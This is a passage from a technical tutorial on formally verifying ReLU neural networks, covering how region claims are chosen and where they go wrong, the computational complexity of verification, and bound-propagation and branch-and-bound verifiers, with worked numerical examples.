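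Version 2.0 comes with programs that check a file for errors, such as a reference to X[2] in a network with two inputs. These programs can't determine whether the claim is worth proving.

A region may include inputs whose correct label differs from the required one. For epsilon-balls, comparing pairs of test images can reveal some such cases. Suppose two test images have different correct labels and differ by at most 2 × epsilon at every pixel. The image halfway between them then lies in both balls, and no classifier can give it both labels, so at least one of the two claims is false for any network. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and epsilon = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so the claims for a 3 and a 7 always contradict each other.

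Passing this test doesn't show that the region is well chosen. The region may still contain an image that people would label differently, even if the test set has nothing like it. Looking at some of the most heavily altered images in the region helps, but this is also sampling and has the same limits.

The output condition can be wrong too. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues checked it on 36 networks, all for cases where the previous advisory was a turn, and found counterexamples for 35. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The competition still uses property 2,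 which is fine for comparing verifiers, but a violation is not evidence that the networks are unsafe.

A writing mistake can have the same effect. In the cruise-control example, Demarchi and colleagues give a formula that limits the car's acceleration to between -3 and 1, but their explanation gives the range as -1 to 3. A network that brakes at -2 satisfies the formula but violates the range in the explanation, and a verifier checks only the range entered in the file.

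Some regions are too small to matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image are about 0.0039 apart. A ball with a smaller epsilon than that contains no ordinary digital image except the original, which can be checked by running the classifier once. Vehicle's epsilon of 0.005 is just large enough to let each pixel change by one level. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, a robot's camera moves by distances such as 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, which is surely less than a real robot's camera shakes.

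Claims about small regions are attractive because they are easier to prove. If a claim holds for one ball, it also holds for every smaller ball with the same centre, so someone who keeps shrinking epsilon will often reach a size at which the verifier returns "holds". Katz and colleagues tried five values of epsilon on one ACAS Xu network. Around one input, the claim failed at 0.05 and held at 0.025, while around another it held even at 0.1. They concluded that people have to set acceptable thresholds for each input individually. The competition offers little guidance on choosing epsilon, because its organisers need problems of suitable difficulty. For the power-grid networks, for example, the researchers adjusted the size of the region according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. Someone who needs a guarantee should instead base epsilon on how much the input can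 really vary, and keep that value even if the verifier then returns "unknown".

An empty region is worse than a small one, because no input can violate the claim and the correct answer is "holds" for every network. Swapping the limits, so that x1 must be at least 1.4 and at most 0.6, produces an empty region. Wrong units can do the same. Suppose the file correctly restricts an angle to between -3.14 and 3.14 radians, and the writer then adds a range of 20 to 40, thinking in degrees. No angle satisfies both ranges. Without the first restriction, the region would contain only angles outside the range for which the engineers designed the network. To catch an empty region, we can delete the output condition and run the verifier again. If the region contains any inputs, the verifier should find one easily.

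Finally, the classifier may give the wrong label to the centre, in which case a proof of local robustness shows that it gives the same wrong label to the whole region. The example network gives B to every point within 0.2 of (1, 0.2), so it is locally robust there even if the correct label is A. Katz and colleagues define local robustness by the network's own label at the centre, which makes sense when nobody knows the correct label and we can only ask for consistency. Otherwise it's better to write the dataset's label into the claim, as Vehicle does, and run a point check on the centre first.

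### Why "every picture of a cat" isn't a region yet

All the regions so far are defined by inequalities on the inputs. To state the claim that a classifier recognises every picture of a cat, we would need inequalities that all pictures of cats satisfy and no other images do, and nobody knows how to write them. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) call finding a suitable formal statement of the problem one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI systems.

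One proposal defines a counterexample as an input that meets three conditions. It must belong to a set of permitted inputs, be close enough to the original under some measure of distance, and change the network's behaviour in a specified way. The measure could in principle reflect how similar two images look to a person, rather than compare their pixels. Separating the conditions makes it easier to see what different researchers have assumed, but somebody still has to supply the set and the measure.

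The usual substitute for the set of all cat images is a set of epsilon-balls around known cat photographs. Dreossi and colleagues note that pixel changes of this kind ignore context and may not produce realistic images. The balls also leave out most cat images. For example, a photograph of the same cat from the other side differs greatly at many pixels, so it lies outside any ball small enough to be useful.

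A second network can also define the set. With version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, one could claim that whenever network G labels an image "cat", network F does too. But the claim doesn't cover any cats that G fails to recognise, and if G mistakes a fox for a cat, F has to make the same mistake for the claim to hold. Generative models have a similar weakness. In one of the competition's problems, a generative model draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network, trained together with it, estimates the distance from the picture. The claim is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which could be true even if the pictures looked nothing like a road.

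Geometry can define a region without a trained network. The MetaRoom problems start from a detailed three-dimensional scan, from which a program can calculate what the camera would see after a given movement. The claim then covers every image in which each pixel stays between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. This box of pixel ranges is built from realistic views, but it also contains images that no camera position would produce. The method works only for scenes that someone has scanned, and so far only for tiny movements.

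A network can be worth training even when its task already has a mathematical definition. The engineers behind ACAS Xu had a table of the correct advisories, but it took up more than 2 gigabytes, so they trained networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Albarghouthi's argument that such a definition would leave little reason to train a network is therefore persuasive for recognizing cats, but not for ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to property 8, the network's output also disagreed with the table, and they treated it as a fault to correct by retraining. For property 2, the engineers had to decide whether the behaviour was acceptable.

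Without such a reference, we can still state conditions that any correct network must meet, as Qin and colleagues do for the pendulum. These conditions help find faults, but a bad network can satisfy them. A network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point never adds energy, so it meets the energy condition for every possible state. Even with a perfect definition of "picture of a cat", a classifier that labels every image "cat" would satisfy the claim that all pictures of cats are labeled "cat". We would also need a claim about the images that aren't cats.

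## Why a claim about a region is hard to decide

A verifier can support the answer "violated" with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. The answer "holds" has no such simple check. Claims about regions can be proved, but for some networks every known method needs an extremely long proof.

### Counterexamples are short proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes this imbalance using classes of questions. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. The question "Does this region contain a counterexample?" is in NP because a counterexample is such a proof.

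The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Deciding whether a region claim holds is in coNP, because a counterexample proves that the claim is false. Many true claims also have short proofs, but nobody has found a type of proof that is short for all of them. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

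A counterexample might not be short, because its coordinates are real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Katz and colleagues argued that one can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they didn't show that whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to count as short. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap and avoided it by using activation patterns instead.

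### Activation patterns and linear pieces

The activation pattern of an input records which ReLUs are on and which are off. If we fix the pattern, every ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so each score becomes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network is then linear on all inputs that share the pattern. The example network has two ReLUs, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), and therefore four patterns:

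| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Margin for A (h1 - h2 - 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 >= 0 and x1 >= x2 | 2 × x2 - 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 >= 0 and x1 <= x2 | x1 + x2 - 1 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 <= 0 and x1 >= x2 | x2 - x1 - 1 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 <= 0 and x1 <= x2 | -1 |

Finding the lowest margin for one pattern is a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. For the square around (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.4, there are four to solve:

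```
h1 on,  h2 on     lowest value of 2*x2 - 1      0.2, where x2 = 0.6
h1 on,  h2 off    lowest value of x1 + x2 - 1   0.2, at (0.6, 0.6)
h1 off (both)     no such input, because x1 + x2 is at least 1.2
```

The lowest margin in the square is 0.2, which proves the claim for every point in the square. With epsilon = 0.6, the first two programs both give -0.2, and (0.4, 0.4) is again a counterexample. For any epsilon below 1, the lowest margin is 1 - 2 × epsilon, so the claim holds exactly when epsilon is less than 0.5.

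An activation pattern can also serve as a short proof that a counterexample exists. It takes one bit per ReLU, and a checker only has to solve the linear program for that pattern. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, used patterns to close the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits, so if a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down.

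### How many patterns there can be

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has 2^n conceivable patterns. Many of these may never occur, and the number that do depends heavily on the number of inputs.

In a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 hidden neurons, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. The second crosses the first at most once and adds at most two pieces, the third adds at most three, and so on. With 100 lines, there are at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 5,051 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer that solves 1,000 linear programs per second could check them all in about five seconds.

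Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the general formula for any number of inputs d. Below, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n:

```
most pieces  =  1 + C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, d)

n = 100, d = 2       1 + 100 + 4,950  =  5,051
n = 100, d = 784     2^100            =  about 1.3 x 10^30
```

With 784 inputs, as for a 28 by 28 image, the sum counts every possible subset of the 100 neurons, so it equals 2^100. A network can reach this number if each of the first 100 pixels has its own neuron, which switches on when the pixel is more than half bright. Every pattern then occurs, because each pixel can be bright or dark independently of the others. Checking all the patterns at a billion linear programs per second would take about 40 trillion years.

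For a fixed number of input variables, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry concluded that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time in this case. But the exponent rises with the number of input variables, so the result is of little use for images.

Each additional layer can cut the pieces again. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. By the formula, the first layer creates at most about 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can cut every existing piece into up to that many again, so the limit after six layers is about 2 × 10^38. This is far fewer than the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) conceivable patterns for 300 ReLUs, but still far too many to list. But it is only an upper limit, and Katz and colleagues did prove properties of these networks.

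### Turning a logic puzzle into a classifier

Even with so many patterns, verification might be easy if there were a way to avoid going through them all. To show that such a shortcut is unlikely, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a well-known problem from logic, into questions about neural networks.

A 3-SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false. It consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must be true at once. The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a tiny example:

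```
(a or b or c)  and  (not a or not b or c)
```

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, a question called the P versus NP problem.

To translate the formula, we write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not a" becomes 1 - a. A clause is false only if its three terms are all 0. One ReLU per clause can detect this:

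```
clause 1     u1 = ReLU(1 - a - b - c)
clause 2     u2 = ReLU(1 - (1 - a) - (1 - b) - c)  =  ReLU(a + b - c - 1)
```

Each clause's ReLU outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. This works when the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can also be fractions. Consider the formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)", which can never be true. If a = 1/2, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so both ReLUs output 0, as if the clauses were true.

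The translation therefore needs something that detects fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons, which they called a gadget, to restrict each input to values very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that this gadget in fact accepted every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with one that bends at 1/2, and Katz and colleagues later published a different repair. A version of Sälzer and Lange's gadget with the sign reversed looks like this:

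```
p(x) = ReLU(1/2 - ReLU(1/2 - x) - ReLU(x - 1/2))

x        0      1/4     1/2     3/4     1
p(x)     0      1/4     1/2     1/4     0
```

For x between 0 and 1, p(x) is the distance from x to the nearer endpoint, so it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

We build a classifier with two labels, A and B. The score for B is always 0, and the score for A is u1 + u2 + p(a) + p(b) + p(c), so this sum is also the margin for A. The region is the cube where a, b and c each lie between 0 and 1, which is the epsilon-ball with epsilon = 0.5 around (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The claim is that A has the higher score everywhere in this cube.

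| Input (a, b, c) | u1 | u2 | p(a) + p(b) + p(c) | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the terms can be negative, so the margin is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and both clauses are true. The last row is such a case, and it gives a solution of the formula in which a is true and b and c are false. Its zero margin is a tie, which counts as a violation of the region claim. If the formula had no solution, the region claim would hold. A verifier that decides the region claim therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution.

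The construction also works without ties. Suppose a formula has no solution and each clause contains three different variables. At every corner of the cube, some clause is false, which makes the margin at least 1. Moving away from the corner can lower that clause's ReLU, but it raises the p terms by at least as much, so the margin is at least 1 throughout the cube. If we raise score B by 1/2, every tie therefore becomes a clear win for B, while A still wins everywhere if the formula has no solution.

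With three variables, we could check all eight corners. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 corners, but its network needs only three ReLUs per variable and one per clause. A verifier that decided every region claim in polynomial time would also decide 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in this sense, as every problem in NP. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is both NP-hard and in NP, so it is NP-complete.

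### Simple networks and small regions

Even simple networks can be hard to verify. Inside the cube, the outer ReLU in p(x) never receives a negative number, so we can leave it out, and the example formula then needs only eight hidden neurons. Sälzer and Lange used this kind of simplification to prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved it NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

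Nor does a small region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for every region that contains at least a tiny ball. They started with a problem about points joined by links, each with a positive or negative weight. Can we divide the points into two groups so that the weights of the links between the groups add up to more than zero? Their network has one input per point and two ReLUs per link:

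```
output  =  sum over all links (i, j) of
           weight(i, j) x [ ReLU(xi - xj) + ReLU(xj - xi) ]
```

The bracketed expression equals the distance between xi and xj. If we give every point in one group the value 0 and every point in the other the value 1, the output is the total weight of the links between the groups. The network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output. A positive output therefore stays positive as the inputs shrink towards zero. If a counterexample exists anywhere, there is one as close to the centre as we like, so reducing epsilon doesn't make the claim easier to decide. Froese, Grillo and Skutella could move the centre to any chosen input by adding biases.

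### Networks that round their numbers

These results assume exact arithmetic, but real computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so a region contains only finitely many inputs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that even then, the problem remains NP-complete for linear conditions. The 3-SAT translation still works because its weights and biases are simple numbers such as 0, 1 and 1/2, which even very crude number formats can represent exactly.

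Some researchers also use conditions on individual bits, such as "the last bit of the output is 0". These make the problem harder only if the number format is also part of the question:

| What the verifier receives | Linear conditions | Conditions on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| A network already stored in a limited format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An exact network and the format in which to run it | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

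PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. The jump to PSPACE has to do with how briefly we can describe a format. We need only the seven digits of 1,000,000 to specify a format's length in bits, but writing a single input value in that format takes a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question.

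Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness result in 2021. According to Alsmann and colleagues, other researchers misread it as showing that limited precision itself makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues showed that PSPACE is also enough for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with fixed-size exponents, but left the exact difficulty open for general floating-point numbers. That open question matters little for networks that run in ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit formats, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the rounded network.

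### Few inputs and few layers

The 3-SAT translation uses one input per variable, so it doesn't show whether networks with few inputs are hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. We can always decide a claim by listing the network's linear pieces and solving linear programs on each. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each, this takes roughly n^(k × d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network and the claim.

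That running time is polynomial for fixed k and d, but it can still be too long to be practical. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, n^d is 10^30, whereas an algorithm that took 2^d × n^2 steps would need only about a billion. Its running time would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the power of n would stay at 2. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in d if it has an algorithm like this, where the power of n doesn't depend on d.

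Froese and colleagues showed that verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, even for networks with one hidden layer. They started from the problem of deciding whether we can pick one person from each of k groups so that everyone picked knows everyone else. This problem is hard for a class called W[1], whose hardest problems are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable.

The network has only one input per group, whose value encodes the person picked from that group. The codes come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies both people, and the network can test whether they know each other. If a solution exists, the network's highest output is k + k(k - 1)/2, the number of people picked plus the number of pairs among them. Otherwise, it is at least 1 lower. With more hidden layers, verification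 is hard for higher classes in the same series, W[2], W[3] and so on.

Reducing the number of inputs to one doesn't make deep networks easy either. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a single input if the number of layers can grow. We can see how one input can produce so many pieces from a layer with two ReLUs:

```
t(x) = 2 x ReLU(x) - 4 x ReLU(x - 1/2)       for x from 0 to 1
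```

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we feed the result into another layer of the same kind, the output rises and falls twice. After 30 layers, which contain only 60 ReLUs, the function has 2^30 linear pieces, or about a billion.

### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the pieces is essentially the fastest possible method. Their conclusion relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(c × n) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. The hypothesis turned out to be false less than two months after the September 2026 version of their paper. OpenAI announced a refutation with a computer-checked proof on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, which an internal Claude model found independently.

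The claim that listing the pieces is essentially optimal has therefore lost its support, but it may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point about all results that relied on the hypothesis. The translation by Froese and colleagues also remains valid, so a much faster way to verify networks with few inputs would still give a much faster way to solve the puzzle about groups of people.

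The NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms take fewer than 2^(c × n) steps for every fixed c once n is large enough, but they are still far from polynomial. The W[1]-hardness proofs also hold, but they rule out fixed-parameter algorithms only if the hardest problems in W[1] have none. The hypothesis was one reason to believe that they have none. That belief now has somewhat less support, though nobody has disproved it.

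The refutation doesn't make verification faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search.

Even in theory, a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't speed up every problem in NP. In *Computational Complexity*'s example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same probably applies to network verification, since a direct translation would need variables for the bits of every number the network computes.

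### Randomly changed weights

The hard networks described so far have carefully chosen weights. Perhaps their difficulty depends on those exact weights, and small random changes would make them easy to verify. Something similar happens with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but after small random changes to those problems its average running time is polynomial.

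In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) showed that small random changes to a network's parameters do not make verification easy in general. An adversary first chooses a network with weights and biases between -1 and 1, and random noise then changes each of them, typically by about 0.0005. Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

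The proof also uses 3-SAT, but it must ensure that the noise doesn't change the answer. In a network like the one for our small formula, the gap between the two possible answers stays the same as the formula grows, while the combined effect of the noise increases. Soltanalian therefore started from a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every choice of values leaves at least 10% of the clauses false.

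For a formula with m clauses, the highest output of Soltanalian's network is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. The claim sets a limit halfway between the two cases, so the highest output is at least m/60 (about 0.017 × m) from that limit. The bounds in the proof imply that the noise moves the output by less than about 0.009 × m on average. Both figures grow in proportion to m, so the distance to the limit stays larger than the average shift from noise. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(-m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

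### What the worst case says about trained networks

All these results show that some networks are hard to verify, but not that training tends to produce them. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict running times for trained networks, and that polynomial-time algorithms may exist for networks with special structure or with large margins from training.

The difficulty of deciding a claim about a small region can depend heavily on where the region is centred. In Froese, Grillo and Skutella's hard networks, every hidden neuron receives exactly zero at the centre, so even the tiniest move can switch neurons on or off. A trained network is unlikely to behave like this around an ordinary photograph. If no ReLU receives exactly zero at the photograph, then none of them switches within some ball around it, and a single linear program decides the claim for that ball, though the ball may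 be too small to be useful.

In a larger ball, the important number is how many ReLUs can switch. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the region is linear there and adds no patterns. In the example network, h1 is on everywhere in the square with epsilon = 0.4, so only two of the four patterns occur. If only 20 of a network's 300 ReLUs can switch within a region, there are at most 2^20 patterns (about a million) instead of 2^300.

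Katz and colleagues found that solvers not designed for neural networks ran into the exponential growth and could handle only very small networks. With their own verifier, many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter for the answer, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. We can't predict from complexity theory which of these cases a particular trained network will resemble, so we have to run a verifier.

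## How a verifier decides a claim about a region

A verifier starts by computing a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin provably never falls below anywhere in the region. If this bound is positive, the claim holds. If it is zero or negative, the claim may still be true, because the bound may be well below the lowest margin in the region. The verifier then has to tighten the bound or find a counterexample, but it rarely lists all the activation patterns in the region.

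### Solving the example in stages

Take the square around (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.4, where both inputs run from 0.6 to 1.4. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it:

```
x1 + x2   lies between  1.2 and 2.8     h1 is on, between 1.2 and 2.8
x1 - x2   lies between -0.8 and 0.8     h2 is undecided, between 0 and 0.8

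margin = h1 - h2 - 1  >=  1.2 - 0.8 - 1  =  -0.6
```

For any epsilon below 1, the bound is 2 - 4 × epsilon - 1. At epsilon = 0.4 the bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown".

We can do better by keeping h1 and h2 as functions of the inputs. Since h1 is on everywhere, it equals x1 + x2. The other neuron has a bend, but it never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

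```
  h2
 0.8 |                               *
 0.6 |                       .   /
 0.4 |               .       /
 0.2 |       .           /
 0.0 *===============/
    -0.8             0              0.8     x1 - x2

 dots: the line 0.5 (x1 - x2) + 0.4          = and /: the ReLU itself
```

Replacing h2 by this line can only lower the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

```
margin  >=  (x1 + x2) - 0.5 (x1 - x2) - 0.4 - 1
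         =  0.5 x1 + 1.5 x2 - 1.4
        >=  0.5 (0.6) + 1.5 (0.6) - 1.4  =  -0.2
```

This is closer but still "unknown". The remaining step is to split the square into two cases, according to the sign of x1 - x2:

```
x1 >= x2:   h2 = x1 - x2,   margin = 2 x2 - 1       >=  0.2
x1 <= x2:   h2 = 0,         margin = x1 + x2 - 1    >=  0.2
```

Every point of the square belongs to at least one case, so the claim holds.

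With epsilon = 0.6, the straight-line bound is lowest at the corner (0.4, 0.4). A verifier can run the network there to compute the real margin. The margin is -0.2, so the answer is "violated".

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At epsilon = 0.4 | Proves the claim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 - 4 × epsilon | -0.6 | epsilon < 0.25 |
| Straight line for h2 | 1 - 3 × epsilon | -0.2 | epsilon < 0.333 |
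| Split on x1 - x2 | 1 - 2 × epsilon | 0.2 | epsilon < 0.5 |

### Why the cheap bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic combines values that never occur together. In the square with epsilon = 0.4, h1 reaches its lowest value, 1.2, only at (0.6, 0.6), and h2 reaches its highest value, 0.8, only at (1.4, 0.6). The bound of -0.6 assumes both values at once, which would require x1 to be both 0.6 and 1.4. In a deeper network, the next layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

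Straight lines avoid much of this because they record how each neuron depends on the inputs. A small network in Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows how much this can help. Its inputs run from -2 to 2, and the claim is that its output stays above -5:

```
a = ReLU(x1 + x2)      b = ReLU(-x1 - x2)      output = -a - b
```

Both a and b can reach 4, so intervals give a lower bound of -8. The straight-line bounds are a <= 0.5 (x1 + x2) + 2 and b <= 0.5 (-x1 - x2) + 2. Adding them cancels the inputs and leaves a + b <= 4. The output is therefore at least -4, its exact minimum, and the claim holds without a split even though both ReLUs are undecided.

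In our example, the margin is lowest at (0.6, 0.6), among other points. There, x1 - x2 and h2 are both zero, but the line is at 0.4. This gap of 0.4 accounts for the whole difference between the bound of -0.2 and the true minimum of 0.2.

### From one point to a ball

A point check can also become a proof about a ball if we know how quickly the margin can change. Suppose that changing every input by at most epsilon changes the margin by at most L × epsilon. The smallest such L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, or its largest rate of change. If the margin at the centre is m, then:

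```
margin anywhere in the ball  >=  m - L x epsilon

so the label is safe for every epsilon below m / L
```

The margin at (1, 1) is 1. To find L, we add up the absolute values of the coefficients in the margin's formula for each activation pattern and take the largest sum. The formulas 2 × x2 - 1, x1 + x2 - 1 and x2 - x1 - 1 all give 2, and the constant formula -1 gives 0. So L is 2, and the claim holds for every epsilon below 1/2. In this example 1/2 is the exact limit, but the method usually gives too small a radius, because the margin seldom falls at its fastest rate all the way from the centre of the region to its edge.

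Finding the exact L requires finding the steepest linear piece, and there are again too many patterns to check. The usual shortcut bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. In the first layer, changing both inputs by epsilon changes each sum by at most 2 × epsilon. ReLU never increases a change. The margin subtracts h2 from h1, so it can change by up to twice as much as either of them. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, which guarantees only epsilon below 0.25, the same as intervals. Both methods are loose because they allow for h1 falling by its maximum while h2 rises by its maximum, which can't happen.

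How much the shortcut underestimates the radius depends on how we measure distance. Under straight-line distance, each of the two layers stretches a change by a factor of at most the square root of 2, so the product is exactly 2 and we get a disc of radius 0.5. But in deep networks, the overestimates from each layer multiply. The collision-avoidance networks have seven layers of weights, so if the estimate for each were twice the true rate, the guaranteed radius could be 128 times too small.

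This method is attractive because we compute L once and can then use it for every input. The example network has a margin of 3 at (2, 2), so with L = 4, one run is enough to prove that every input within 0.75 of that point gets the label A.

### Linear bound propagation

Most leading verifiers apply the straight-line method to whole networks. CROWN is the best-known version. Suppose a ReLU receives a sum z between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it outputs 0. Otherwise it is undecided, and the method encloses it between two lines:

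```
alpha x z   <=   ReLU(z)   <=   u (z - l) / (u - l)        with alpha from 0 to 1
```

The method then works backwards through the network:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each undecided ReLU by one of its lines. If its weight in the sum is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line.
3. Express the sums z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
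4. Minimise the resulting linear expression. In a box, this means setting each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest if it is negative.

If there are several rival labels, the verifier bounds the margin against each one. It finds the limits l and u for a hidden neuron by the same procedure, treating that neuron as the output. A single bound takes about as much computation as a pass through the network, but every hidden neuron needs two. Graphics processors (GPUs) can calculate many bounds at once.

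Every alpha between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give better bounds than others. Take the claim that B wins in the square around (0.5, 0.25) with epsilon = 0.2, so that x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.05 to 0.45. The margin for B is h2 + 1 - h1. Now h2 has a positive weight, so we need its lower line:

```
margin for B  >=  alpha (x1 - x2) + 1 - (x1 + x2)  >=  -0.15 + 0.25 alpha

alpha = 0     -0.15     unknown
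alpha = 1      0.10     holds
```

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used gradients to search for good values of alpha, and this method is now called alpha-CROWN. The bound is valid whenever the search stops. They estimated that this method is ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program for the same purpose.

### The limit on bounding neurons one at a time

The lines z and 0 below an undecided ReLU and the sloping line above it form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A linear program can use the full triangle for every neuron at once, so it gives the best bound possible when treating each ReLU separately as a function of its own sum. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that, given the same l and u, CROWN with the best choice of alpha can match the linear program's bound but not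 beat it. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The barrier appears in our example. With epsilon = 0.4, the linear program also gives -0.2 because only the sloping line of the triangle affects the result, and no choice of alpha improves it.

Narrower limits l and u make the triangles smaller. Xu and colleagues found that their method could give better bounds than a linear program built on the original limits, because changing alpha also narrowed the limits of later neurons. But each neuron still gets its own triangle, and the gaps remain.

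To get past the barrier without splitting, a verifier has to use more information than a neuron's own sum. In the example, we can use the fact that neither input is below 0.6. If h2 is off, it is 0, which is at most x1 - 0.6. If it is on, it is x1 - x2, which is also at most x1 - 0.6. Therefore:

```
margin  >=  (x1 + x2) - (x1 - 0.6) - 1  =  x2 - 0.4  >=  0.2
```

This proves the claim in one step. A neuron with hundreds of inputs can have an enormous number of such inequalities, so a verifier needs a way to pick useful ones. The 2026 competition winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, adds inequalities called cutting planes but also relies on splitting.

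### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats the procedure from the example until no undecided piece is left:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, stop with "holds".
2. Run the network on a promising point. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop with "violated".
3. Split the region into two pieces and bound each of them.
4. Discard every piece whose bound is positive. Choose one of the others and return to step 2. If none remain, the claim holds.

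Bunel and colleagues showed that several seemingly different verifiers were all versions of this procedure. The verifiers differed in how they computed bounds, which piece they examined next and how they split it.

A verifier can split on a ReLU, as we did, or cut the range of an input in half. Cutting x1 in the example with epsilon = 0.4 takes two cuts instead of one split:

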